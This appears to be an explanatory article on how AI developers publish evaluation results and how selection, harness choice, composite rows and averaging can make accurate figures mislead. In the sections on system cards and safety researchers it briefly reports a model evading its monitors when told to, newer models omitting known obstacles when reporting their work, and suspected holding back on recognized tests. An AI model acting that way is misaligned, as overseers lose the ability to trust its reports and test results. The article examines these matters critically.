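# How AI Evaluation Results Are Disclosed, and How Accurate Figures Can Mislead

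## What do developers publish about their tests, and who relies on it?

Companies that build AI models test them before release and publish many of the results. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic, the maker of Claude, release new models with dozens of scores for coding, mathematics, office work and safety. Customers compare these scores before they buy, investors take them as signs of who is ahead, and officials use them to judge risk. Developers still mostly decide which tests to report, how to combine the results and which rival models to include for comparison, so the published results can give a false impression of a model even when every number is correct.

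### From a test run to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. A simple coding benchmark might contain 100 short programs, each with one bug. The model receives a program and a description of the bug, then edits the code. The task counts as solved if the edited code passes every hidden check. In a test run, the model goes through all the tasks once. A model that repairs 80 programs scores 80%.

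A hundred bugs are a small sample of all possible bugs, so the 80% score has a margin of error. The usual 95% confidence interval is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or about 8 points either way, so a rival that scores 84% may be no better.

The score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing effort and number of attempts that the tester allows. The number of attempts alone can change a score considerably. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives two results for SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a compiled program does without its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% and 68.7%. Comparing the two models is fair when both have the same number of attempts, but comparing 99.2% with 55.9% would give GPT-6 Astra up to four attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol only one.

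A result can also depend on the scaffold, or harness, which is the software that gives a model tools and runs it through a task. In the bug test, a scaffold might let the model run the program, read the error message and try again. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, and its maker, ARC Prize, published two scores for one model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000. With a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, it scored 99.9% at a cost of $19,000.

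OpenAI defends its settings as closer to real-world use. ARC Prize leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, as The Decoder reported when the two disagreed over an earlier model. Neither score is the "true" one, and which is more useful depends on the reader's purpose. The 99.9% is more informative for a customer who will run Astra with OpenAI's settings, and the 62.7% for someone choosing between companies.

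### The path to a headline figure

A developer starts with the record of each run, which contains the prompt, every command the model issued and the outcome of every check. In the bug test, the developer could see from that record whether the 20 failures were scattered or whether the model failed on every program in one language. The score is 80% either way, so outsiders cannot tell which happened unless the developer also publishes disaggregated results, with a separate score for each type of task.

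The fullest public account is usually the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. It grew out of the "model card" that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, and the two names now overlap. The NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, complained in *AI System Disclosures* (2024) that these documents varied too much for readers to compare models, or even to tell whether a developer was hiding something or didn't know it. Comparison is still hard. In *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards totalling about 476,000 words, some 32 hours of reading at 250 words a minute, and found that laboratories often test different things, or run the same benchmark with different versions, tools or settings.

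Developers may also publish a summary of the full report. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The full *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) runs to about 248,000 characters. OpenAI also published the card's opening section as a separate public page, the *Safety overview* (2026), which makes seven points in about 6,200 characters, a fortieth of the length.

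| Subject | Full system card | Short overview |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help) | Refusal rates with 95% confidence intervals; a note that the attacks targeted earlier models | "Significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol; no rates |
| Prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in web pages or files) | Resistance up from 96.23% to 99.79% | "Significantly more robust"; no rates |
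| Harmful requests with images | General improvement; a decline on hateful content, not statistically significant | No mention |
| Alignment (whether the model stays within its instructions) | Half as many serious flags as Sol in a simulation of 54,000 coding tasks; a pointer to the limits of the tests | The same result; no pointer to the limits in the launch-day version |
| Monitorability (how well people can oversee the model by reading its reasoning) | A decline, with detailed results | The decline, in plain words |

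The jailbreak row has the most consequential gap. OpenAI explains in the card that it built the fixed set of attacks to defeat earlier models, so those models were expected to score low. Part of Astra's advantage on that test therefore comes from how OpenAI built it, which the overview leaves out. The claimed improvement is probably real, because Astra also did better against adaptive attackers that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, but readers of the overview can't judge how large it is.

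The alignment row calls for more caution. OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of those limits on September 9, according to its change log, so the missing sentence may have been added to the card later rather than cut from the overview. OpenAI does admit in the overview that Astra can sometimes evade its monitors when testers tell it to.

A short summary can also include the breakdown of an overall figure. The model summaries on Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) cover only "select" safety tests and send readers to the system card for the rest. The summary for Claude Haiku 5.5 still gives the overall chance that a prompt-injection attacker succeeds within 15 attempts (7.1%) and the chance for each type of use (0.2% in coding, 4.0% in tool use and 24.4% when the model operates a computer through its screen). A customer who wants the model to operate a computer needs the 24.4% figure.

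Developers use launch posts to present headline figures, single numbers meant to represent many results. OpenAI opened its Astra post by calling the model the world's "most intelligent and aligned", and cited 98% on a mathematics benchmark, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The tables further down include results that fit the opening less well, such as a composite index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis on which Astra scored 61.2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. According to a line beneath the tables, each score is the maximum at any effort setting.

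The ARC-AGI-3 row in those tables lists 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A footnote discloses that Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness, but not that Sol ran with ARC Prize's official harness, which, according to The Decoder, discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI knew how much this mattered, because five weeks earlier it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). If ARC Prize did not change its harness between the two tests, Sol's 7.8% is better compared with Astra's 62.7% on the official harness. That rise of 55 points is still a striking advance, but the table implies a rise of 92.

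News coverage tends to omit the footnotes. Techzine's *GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's answer to Fable, begins rolling out* gave 7.8% and 99.9% in one sentence as the scores of the old and new models. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* included a caveat about differing configurations, then summarized the rest of the tables by saying Astra was "at the top of most leaderboards". Journalists can also restore detail, as in The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which was entirely about the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%.

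Coverage of GPT-6.2 Astra also varied in accuracy. OpenAI said that the model beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost. CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades* changed this to "5% less expensive". If Fable cost $100 a task, Astra would cost $5 by OpenAI's figure and $95 by CoinGape's. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported that the measure gave partial credit, that the two models ran at different effort settings, and that Astra's score covered 122 tasks while Fable's covered 113. OpenAI had itself pointed out the nine missing tasks, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

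Those nine tasks probably do not change which model scores higher. OpenAI reported a score of 59.3% for the older Astra in September. If the new model's reported gain of 5.2 points is measured from that score, the new model scored about 64.5% and Fable about 59.0%. If every task counts equally, Fable would score about 62.0% with full marks on all nine tasks and about 54.7% with zero on all nine. The new model's lead could therefore be from 2.5 to 10 points, before accounting for the effort settings.

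If the developer sells shares to the public, the result may finally appear in a filing with a securities regulator. By then, a score of 80% on 100 small bugs could have become a phrase such as "industry-leading coding performance", with no table, footnote or margin of error nearby.

### Who relies on the figures

Buyers want to know how a model will do on their own work, at the settings they will use and at what price. A model's best score across all effort settings is a poor guide to that, and OpenAI warns that the versions it tests may behave slightly differently from ChatGPT. Third-party results can help. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2, the model it had beaten in OpenAI's chosen comparison. The firm also found, more usefully for many companies, that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched the older GPT-6 Astra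 at about 15% of the cost per task.

Investors read benchmark scores as news about competition. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* presented benchmark results as the boost Anthropic wanted before its expected stock market debut. Investors valuing the shares would need to know whether the lead holds under equal conditions and across tests that Anthropic did not pick, and how long such leads tend to last.

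Regulators and legislators face a different difficulty, because weak elicitation can make a model look safe on a test of dangerous skills, whereas strong elicitation makes it look better on a test of useful ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on an internal test of engineering problems, well below the 85% it would expect from a model able to replace its research staff. An official who relies on that gap has to ask how hard the testers tried to get a high score, since a change of harness moved Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) advises policymakers to ask what exactly a company is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match.

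Safety researchers need the most detail, down to individual transcripts, because they look for exceptions. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviews OpenAI's newest card section by section. It quotes OpenAI's finding that both new models resembled GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests "but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". A summary that reported only the overall resemblance would have left out this difference. Mowshowitz also notes that scores declined slightly on OpenAI's own high-level biology tests, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. He suspects that the model recognized some tests and held back, which nobody could check from the totals.

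### When accurate figures mislead

Misleading aggregation means publishing results that are each accurate but together lead a reasonable reader to a conclusion the full results do not support. "Aggregation" here includes choosing results, setting them side by side, and averaging them.

In one test of attacks on models that operate a computer, Anthropic counted 2 successes in 2,800 attempts against Claude Fable 5.1 and 5 in 2,800 against Claude Opus 5. Reporting only that successful attacks were down 60% would have been accurate but misleading, because chance can easily produce a difference of three. Anthropic printed the counts and told readers that it could not distinguish the difference from noise. Every summary leaves things out, but an omission is misleading if a reader who then saw everything would have to give up the summary's conclusion.

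Three other faults can look similar from outside. Invented results are false statements, and a look at the run records would expose them.

Training on test questions, or contamination, inflates a model's score. OpenAI raised this concern about ExploitBench, which uses software flaws that were already public, and built a second version using flaws from the previous three months. On that version, Astra's score fell from 100% to 39.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Contamination could explain the drops, but the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. Whatever the cause, quoting the 100% without the 39.0% would be misleading aggregation. OpenAI published both figures, but only the 100% appeared in the opening paragraph.

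A test can also measure the wrong thing. Stanford HAI gives the example of GPQA, a respected set of science questions that companies cite as evidence of general reasoning ability. If answering such questions is not the same as reasoning, publishing every GPQA result in full would still not show how well a model reasons.

None of this requires an intention to deceive. The Stanford brief says that companies and researchers may overstate a model's abilities "intentionally or unintentionally", and there are many chances to do so unintentionally between running a test and writing a headline about it. CoinGape's writer had no evident reason to understate OpenAI's price advantage. OpenAI had a defensible reason for preferring its own harness, but it still published a row comparing two models tested under different conditions.

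## How does selection make a model look better?

Before publishing a score, the developer chooses which benchmarks to show, which version of the model to test, which runs to count and which tasks to include in the total. These choices are necessary and often have good reasons behind them, but they bias the result when the developer makes them after seeing the scores. For this reason, some fields require preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their choices before testing starts.

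### Which benchmarks to show

If two equally good models take 20 benchmarks and chance decides the winner of each, each model will win about ten. Either developer can then publish a table showing only its model's wins, and every number in it will be correct. A developer can also report benchmarks that no rival uses, which leaves readers with no scores to compare.

A strong result on one part of a benchmark may also be a poor guide to the rest. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) highlights in its main text that GPT-5 scored 96.7% on the telecom part of τ2-bench, a test of customer service tasks, and adds that no model had scored above 49% when the test came out two months earlier. Tables at the end also include the benchmark's retail and airline tasks. GPT-5 beat the older model o3 by 38.5 points on telecom and 0.9 points on retail, but lost to it by 2.2 points on airline tasks.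 It was fair to feature the telecom result because the test was new, but the tables would have been more useful to an airline choosing a model.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* also puts a less favorable coding result in its appendix. It presents GPT-4.1 as a leading coding model based on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, where GPT-4.1 scored 54.6% and GPT-4.5 scored 38.0%. In the appendix, GPT-4.5 did better on SWE-Lancer, which values freelance programming jobs by what they paid. GPT-4.5 earned $186,000 and GPT-4.1 earned $176,000.

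### Which version to test

Developers often finish training with several candidate versions of a model and test them all to decide which to release. If they then publish the winner's score from that same test, that score will probably be too high, because luck as well as ability is likely to have helped the winner.

Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model, each with a true score of 60. Measurement noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two thirds of results fall between 50 and 70. Each version has a 93.3% chance of scoring below 75, and the chance that all ten do is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%. The developer therefore has about a 50% chance of finding at least one version that scores 15 or more points above its true level.

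The average gain comes from the same reasoning. If Φ(z) is the chance that one version scores less than z standard deviations above its true level, the chance that all N versions do is Φ(z)ᴺ. Averaging over every possible value of the highest score gives:

expected gain = σ × ∫ z · N · φ(z) · Φ(z)ᴺ⁻¹ dz

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and φ is the height of the bell curve. For ten versions the integral is 1.54, so a σ of 10 points gives an expected gain of 15.4 points.

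| Equally good versions tested | Expected gain with noise of 10 points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 15.4 |
| 27 | 20.0 |
| 50 | 22.5 |

The first few extra versions add the most to the best score. The gain is also proportional to the noise, so larger tests reduce it. If a model's true score is 80% on a benchmark of 100 bugs, its measured score has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best of ten equally good versions would score about 86%. The gain would be smaller if all ten versions were tested on the same 100 bugs, because they would tend to fail on the same ones. On a fresh test, the winner would average 80%.

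### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operator, Arena (formerly LMArena), turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from who beat whom. On the usual scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

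Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analyzed data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies could test many unreleased versions at once and publish only the score of the version they preferred. To count these versions, they collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025, along with the models' answers about their own identity. They attributed 27 private versions to Meta, 10 to Google, one to the startup Reka and none to academic laboratories. All 27 of Meta's versions appeared in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Including a separate leaderboard for image tasks brought Meta's total to 43.

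The researchers simulated private testing and found that a provider's highest score rose as it tested more versions. The size of the gain is unclear, because the paper gives about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

The researchers also ran an experiment on the live site, entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators. Many of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

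Arena replied that the identical copies' scores had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the criticism, because a company that can enter the same model twice and publish one result can choose the higher score.

Arena's stronger objection, in the technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*, was that the simulation mixed two effects: finding a version that people really prefer, which a leaderboard should help with, and picking a version that got lucky. Arena estimates that luck adds about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive.

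The formula above explains much of the disagreement. The copies of Aya-Vision-8B had margins of error of about 20 points. If those are the usual 95% intervals, the noise had a standard deviation of about 10 points, and luck alone would add about 15 points to the best of 10 versions and 20 to the best of 27. Arena's figure of 11 points for 50 versions implies noise with a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is plausible for models with more votes. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions would require a standard deviation of about 27 points, so it must come mostly from real differences between versions.

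When versions differ in both quality and luck, picking the highest scorer favors both. If quality and luck each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best-scoring of ten versions will appear about 22 points better than the average version, and about 11 of those points will come from better quality.

Even the real part of the improvement may mean only that a version suits the people who vote on Chatbot Arena. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Arena's operators called it "a positive thing" if early testing helps developers fit their models to what millions of people prefer. Singh and colleagues worry that companies are fitting their models to one website. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500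 fixed prompts and uses an AI model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

The two sides also disagree about whether the system was fair. Singh and colleagues believe only certain providers knew they could test many versions. Arena says its policy had been public since March 2024, that any provider could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. An option open to everyone can still favor large companies, which have more versions to test and more staff to follow a leaderboard's rules.

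Singh and colleagues proposed that Arena publish every score permanently and limit each provider to, for example, three private versions at a time. Arena kept its practice of publishing results only for publicly available models. If a provider had tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena planned to mark its score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. That would warn readers about the most heavily selected scores, but a provider that tested exactly ten versions would avoid the label. News coverage also tends to come at launch, before many new votes are in.

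### Composite rows and the Llama 4 case

A developer can gain even more by choosing a different version for each benchmark. In this example, three versions of a model each do well on one test:

| | Coding | Mathematics | Writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 80 | 60 | 60 | 66.7 |
| Version B | 60 | 80 | 60 | 66.7 |
| Version C | 60 | 60 | 80 | 66.7 |
| Best score in each column | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

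The bottom row is a composite of scores from different versions. Each score is real, but no customer can get a model that scores 80 on all three tests. The composite's average is 13.3 points above each version's average. The gain does not depend on luck, so repeating the tests would not reveal it. To detect it, a reader would need to know which version produced each score.

Composite rows can also combine different settings of one model. OpenAI's launch tables for GPT-6 Astra list maximum scores across effort settings, so they may combine settings that no customer would use at once. This problem is milder because customers can change the setting between tasks.

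Meta's Llama 4 is the best-known case of a developer choosing different versions for different purposes. In April 2025, Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models, rose to second place on Chatbot Arena. This puzzled users because the Maverick they could use seemed worse than models ranked below it. According to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, this was probably because Meta had submitted a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality". Meta's launch announcement did call the entry an experimental chat version, but people who saw only the ranking had no reason to suspect that it differed from the Maverick they could use.

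Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, denied on X that the company had trained Llama 4 on test sets. Training on test sets is contamination, which is a separate problem from selection. A company can keep every test question out of its training data and still submit one version of a model to a leaderboard while releasing another.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, described a broader practice in an interview with the Financial Times. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes him as saying that the results "were fudged a little bit", and reports that the team used different models for different benchmarks. If so, the row of scores Meta published combined results from more than one model.

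LeCun's account carries weight because he was a senior insider. But he was also leaving to start his own company and was openly critical of Meta's AI work, so his word alone doesn't establish how widespread the practice was. Meta could settle the matter by publishing which version produced each Llama 4 score. The evidence for the substitution on Chatbot Arena doesn't depend on his testimony, since Meta had labeled that entry experimental.

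LMArena's September 2025 policy limits the leaderboard to generally available models. Enforcing it would exclude a version like Meta's Arena entry, but it would not stop a developer from building a composite row out of results on other benchmarks.

### Which runs to count

A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so a developer also has to decide how to combine repeated attempts. Snorkel AI (2026) distinguishes three measures on its coding benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench. Pass@1 is the share of tasks solved on a single attempt, pass@3 is the share solved at least once in three attempts, and pass^3 is the share solved all three times.

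Claude Opus 5 scored 62.1% on pass@1. If it had a 62.1% chance of solving each task and each attempt were independent, its pass@3 would be 1 − 0.379³, or about 95%, and its pass^3 would be 0.621³, or about 24%. If it instead solved the same tasks every time, all three measures would be 62.1%. Its actual pass@3 and pass^3 probably lie between these extremes, because some tasks are much easier for models than others.

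A programmer who can check each answer and try again may care most about pass@3, while a company that wants to run the model unattended needs something closer to pass^3. If a developer publishes the highest of the three figures without naming the measure, neither can tell whether it fits their use.

Excluding failed attempts can also raise a model's score. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI says it gave models before o3-mini five attempts at each SWE-bench Verified problem and averaged only the attempts that produced a valid, non-empty answer. A model with no valid answers failed the problem. Suppose two of the five attempts were empty and two of the other three were correct. The model would score 67% on that problem under this rule, but 40% if every attempt counted. For o3, OpenAI averaged four attempts and used different software to run the test. The older rule could raise the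 older models' scores but not lower them, so it did not exaggerate o3's improvement.

Counting the best of many attempts is sometimes the cautious choice. When OpenAI tested whether its models could break into a simulated company network, it counted a success if any of 12 attempts worked. No model succeeded unaided even by that standard, which is better evidence of safety than an average over the 12 attempts would have been.

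### Which tasks to count

SWE-bench Verified works like the simple bug test, but with 500 problems from real software projects. OpenAI reported a score of 69.1% for o3, but on only 477 of the problems. OpenAI left out the other 23 because their reference solutions did not reliably pass on its computers.

A score of 69.1% on 477 problems is equivalent to solving about 329.6 of them. (The number can be fractional because OpenAI averaged several attempts.) On all 500 problems, o3 would have scored 65.9% (329.6 / 500) if it had failed the 23 missing ones, and 70.5% (352.6 / 500) if it had solved them all.

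The same calculation works for other models that OpenAI tested on the 477 problems:

| Model | Published score | If it failed all 23 | If it solved all 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 54.6% | 52.1% | 56.7% |
| o3 | 69.1% | 65.9% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5 | 74.9% | 71.5% | 76.1% |

The ranking of these three models does not depend on the missing problems. Even if GPT-5 had failed all 23 and o3 had solved them all, GPT-5 would have finished a percentage point ahead. But the missing problems could change a comparison with another company's model. A model that scored 74% on all 500 problems could be better or worse than GPT-5, depending on how many of the 23 GPT-5 would have solved.

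In its posts on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, OpenAI disclosed the omission and listed the 23 problems, so a rival could recalculate its own score on the remaining 477. OpenAI also calculated the lower figure of 52.1% in the GPT-4.1 post, but it gave no equivalent for o3 or GPT-5 in the GPT-5 post. It excluded the same problems for all three models and had a technical reason, which makes deliberate cherry-picking unlikely.

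Other developers also left out problems. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, calls the practice "fairly common" and notes that Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 problems, then used all 500 for later models. Epoch AI leaves out 16 in its own tests. Readers who compared these scores directly were comparing results on slightly different sets of problems.

The o3 system card also includes a higher score of 71% for a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse harmful requests. Testing that version makes sense in a risk assessment because refusals could hide what the model can do. The 71% is higher than the best case in the table, and it would be wrong to quote it as the score of the o3 that customers received.

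Removing tasks after seeing the results can have a much larger effect. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems, had faulty tests that rejected working solutions. The best score at the time was 80.9%, or about 405 of the 500 problems. If all 82 faulty problems were among the failures, deleting them would have raised that score to 405 out of 418, or 97%.

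Some correction would have been fair, since a model should not lose points for a working solution. But an audit of problems that models often fail mostly finds errors that lower scores. Tests that raise scores by accepting wrong solutions are more likely to belong to problems that models usually pass. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark instead of deleting the faulty problems. Models have since come close to the maximum score anyway. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% as of September 2026.

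Newer benchmarks have the same problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. If a model solved 63% of all the tasks, and none of the tasks it solved were broken, removing the broken ones would raise its score to 90%. A rival that had solved some of the broken tasks would gain less, so the ranking of the two models could change.

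## How do averages and totals hide what matters?

After choosing which results to count, a developer usually combines them, because few readers want hundreds of separate scores. Most combined scores are weighted averages:

overall score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is the score on one part of a test, and each w is that part's weight, or share of the total. The weights add up to 1. Often nobody chooses them deliberately. If a benchmark has 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, and every task counts equally, the easy tasks get a weight of 0.8. The result can mislead even when the arithmetic is correct, which is one reason *Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) treats sound reporting as a separate requirement from sound methods.

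### Different mixes of tasks

Suppose Model A is better than Model B at both easy and hard tasks, but A takes a harder test:

| | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Share of test that is easy | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 40% | 20% | 51% |
| Model B | 90% | 30% | 80% | 78% |

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. B's 27-point lead comes entirely from the easier test. A would score 84% on B's test, 33 points higher than on its own test and 6 points higher than B. B would score only 42% on A's test.

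The paradox cannot arise if both models are scored on the same tasks with the same weights. Developers revise their tests between releases, which makes this harder to arrange than it seems. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic removed two tasks from an automated test of its safeguards against hackers and added seven. It then reran the new version on three older models, so all four scores came from the same tasks. A reader who took the older models' scores from earlier system cards would have been comparing different tests.

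The mix of testing conditions can differ too. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports how often its models responded harmlessly to harmful requests. Some of the models can work with or without "thinking" (reasoning before they answer), and their scores combine both conditions. Mythos 5 always thinks, so its score covers only the thinking condition. The older Claude Opus 4.8 scored 97.46% and Mythos 5 scored 97.09%.

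If Opus 4.8 had scored 96.9% with thinking and 98.0% without (both scores are invented), its average would be about the published figure, but it would be slightly worse than Mythos 5 when both used thinking. Anthropic explains its averaging rule, which reflects the settings users can choose. The score with thinking would be more useful for comparing the models themselves.

### Which mean to use

The usual average is the arithmetic mean, which adds the scores and divides by how many there are. The geometric mean multiplies n scores and takes the nth root. The two can disagree about which model is better:

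| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 50 | 70.0 | 67.1 |
| Model B | 65 | 70 | 67.5 | 67.5 |

The geometric mean penalizes uneven results, and a zero on any test makes it zero. That may suit a buyer whose work needs both skills at once. A buyer who needs only the first skill should look at the Test 1 score instead of either mean.

The choice of weights can also change the ranking. With the arithmetic mean, A wins only if Test 1 counts for more than 44% of the total (the solution of 90w + 50(1 − w) = 65w + 70(1 − w)). A reader who sees only "70.0 against 67.5" cannot know that equal weights are close to the point where the ranking flips.

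The argument for the geometric mean is stronger when the results are ratios, such as "twice the baseline". Philip Fleming and John Wallace made this argument in 1986 about tests of computer speed. Suppose one system scores 20 and 80 on two tests and another scores 40 on both. If the first system is the baseline, the second has ratios of 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so it looks 25% better. If the second is the baseline, the first has ratios of 0.5 and 2, so it looks 25% better instead. The geometric mean of the ratios is 1 in both cases. It always equals the ratio of the two systems' geometric means, so the choice of baseline cannot change the ranking.

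Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive they were with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners in April 2026, and averaged their answers using a geometric mean. The evaluation group METR, in comments that Anthropic published in a later system card, puts the result at about four times. If three people had answered 1, 4 and 16, the geometric mean would be 4 and the arithmetic mean 7. Even the lower figure is a poor guide to the company's overall progress, which Anthropic estimated had sped up by a factor of less than two. METR also suspects that the staff overestimated their own gains.

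### How a composite index sets its weights

Some indexes leave the weights to a statistical model. Anthropic tracks its progress with a version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which turns results from many benchmarks into one number per model. It uses item response theory, a method that exam designers developed to compare students who answered different questions. In the textbook version, the chance that a model solves a task is:

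P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the values of θ, a and b that best reproduce all the known results at once. Because the method estimates difficulty, it can compare models that took different benchmarks, where a plain average would run into Simpson's paradox.

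In this version, the information that a task adds about a model's ability is a²P(1 − P), which is largest when the model has a 50% chance of success. Such a task counts about 13 times as much as an equally sharp one that the model solves 98% of the time. This is sensible, since a test that every strong model nearly aces can't be used to distinguish them. But the choice of benchmarks still matters, because if most test coding, "ability" will mostly mean coding ability.

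Anthropic estimates how much the choice of benchmarks matters by recalculating the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, with a range of 158.2 to 169.0, and Claude Opus 5 scored 160.7, with a range of 157.4 to 167.1. The difference of 1.3 points is small compared with ranges about 10 points wide. But the order of the two models may be more certain than the ranges suggest, because dropping a benchmark can move both scores in the same direction. Resampling also can't show the effect of a skill that none of the benchmarks test.

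Anthropic also recalculates every score in the index when it adds new models, so an older model's score can change even though nobody has retested the model. The company says these shifts are well within its margins of error.

### Combining ranks instead of scores

A benchmark can avoid averaging scores by counting how often each model beats the others. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare this to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. HELM, a large collection of language tests, ranks models this way, while BIG-bench, another such collection, averages scores.

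Counting wins solves the problem of tests with different scales, but it lets a third model decide which of two others comes first. In an example from the paper, three models take nine tasks, and then a fourth, W, joins them:

| Number of tasks | Original order, best first | Order after W joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, W, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X | Y, W, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, W |

At first, X and Y tie with 10 wins each out of 18 comparisons, and Z has 7. When W is added, Y has 19 wins out of 27, X has 16, W has 10 and Z has 9. (The paper gives X 17 wins, apparently by mistake, but this does not affect the order.) The relative order of X, Y and Z stays the same on every task. Y pulls ahead only because it beats W on all nine tasks, while X loses to W on three.

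The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that voting systems cannot avoid this kind of problem, and Zhang and Hardt apply his theorem to benchmarks. With at least three tasks and three models, no method of combining ranks can always meet three conditions: if every task ranks one model above another, the final ranking does too; no single task determines the result; and a third model never changes the order of the other two. The theorem assumes that the method must work for every possible pattern of ranks, and the problem does not arise when all the tasks rank the models the same way.

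Averages of scores can also be unstable, although Arrow's theorem does not cover them. Suppose Model A scores 80 and 60 on two multiple-choice tests with four options per question, and Model B scores 70 and 68. A leads by 70 to 69 on average. If someone replaces half of the first test's answer key with random answers, both models' scores on that test fall toward 25, the score from guessing, to 52.5 for A and 47.5 for B. A still wins the first test and B still wins the second, but B now leads on average by 57.75 to 56.25.

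Zhang and Hardt searched for changes of this kind in 7 benchmarks that average scores and 11 that combine ranks. The more a benchmark's tasks disagreed about which models were best, the more its final ranking could change. They looked for the largest possible change, so ordinary errors in a test would probably do less damage. A benchmark can also produce a stable ranking by testing the same skill many times, so stability is not always a good sign. Broad benchmarks can't easily avoid disagreement, because rankings often differ even between similar tasks (Zhang, 2025, *Why LLM Benchmarking is Broken and How to Fix It*).

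### Success over repeated attempts

The pass@3 and pass^3 measures that Snorkel AI uses extend to any number of attempts. If a model has a chance p of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then over k attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

chance of success every time = pᵏ

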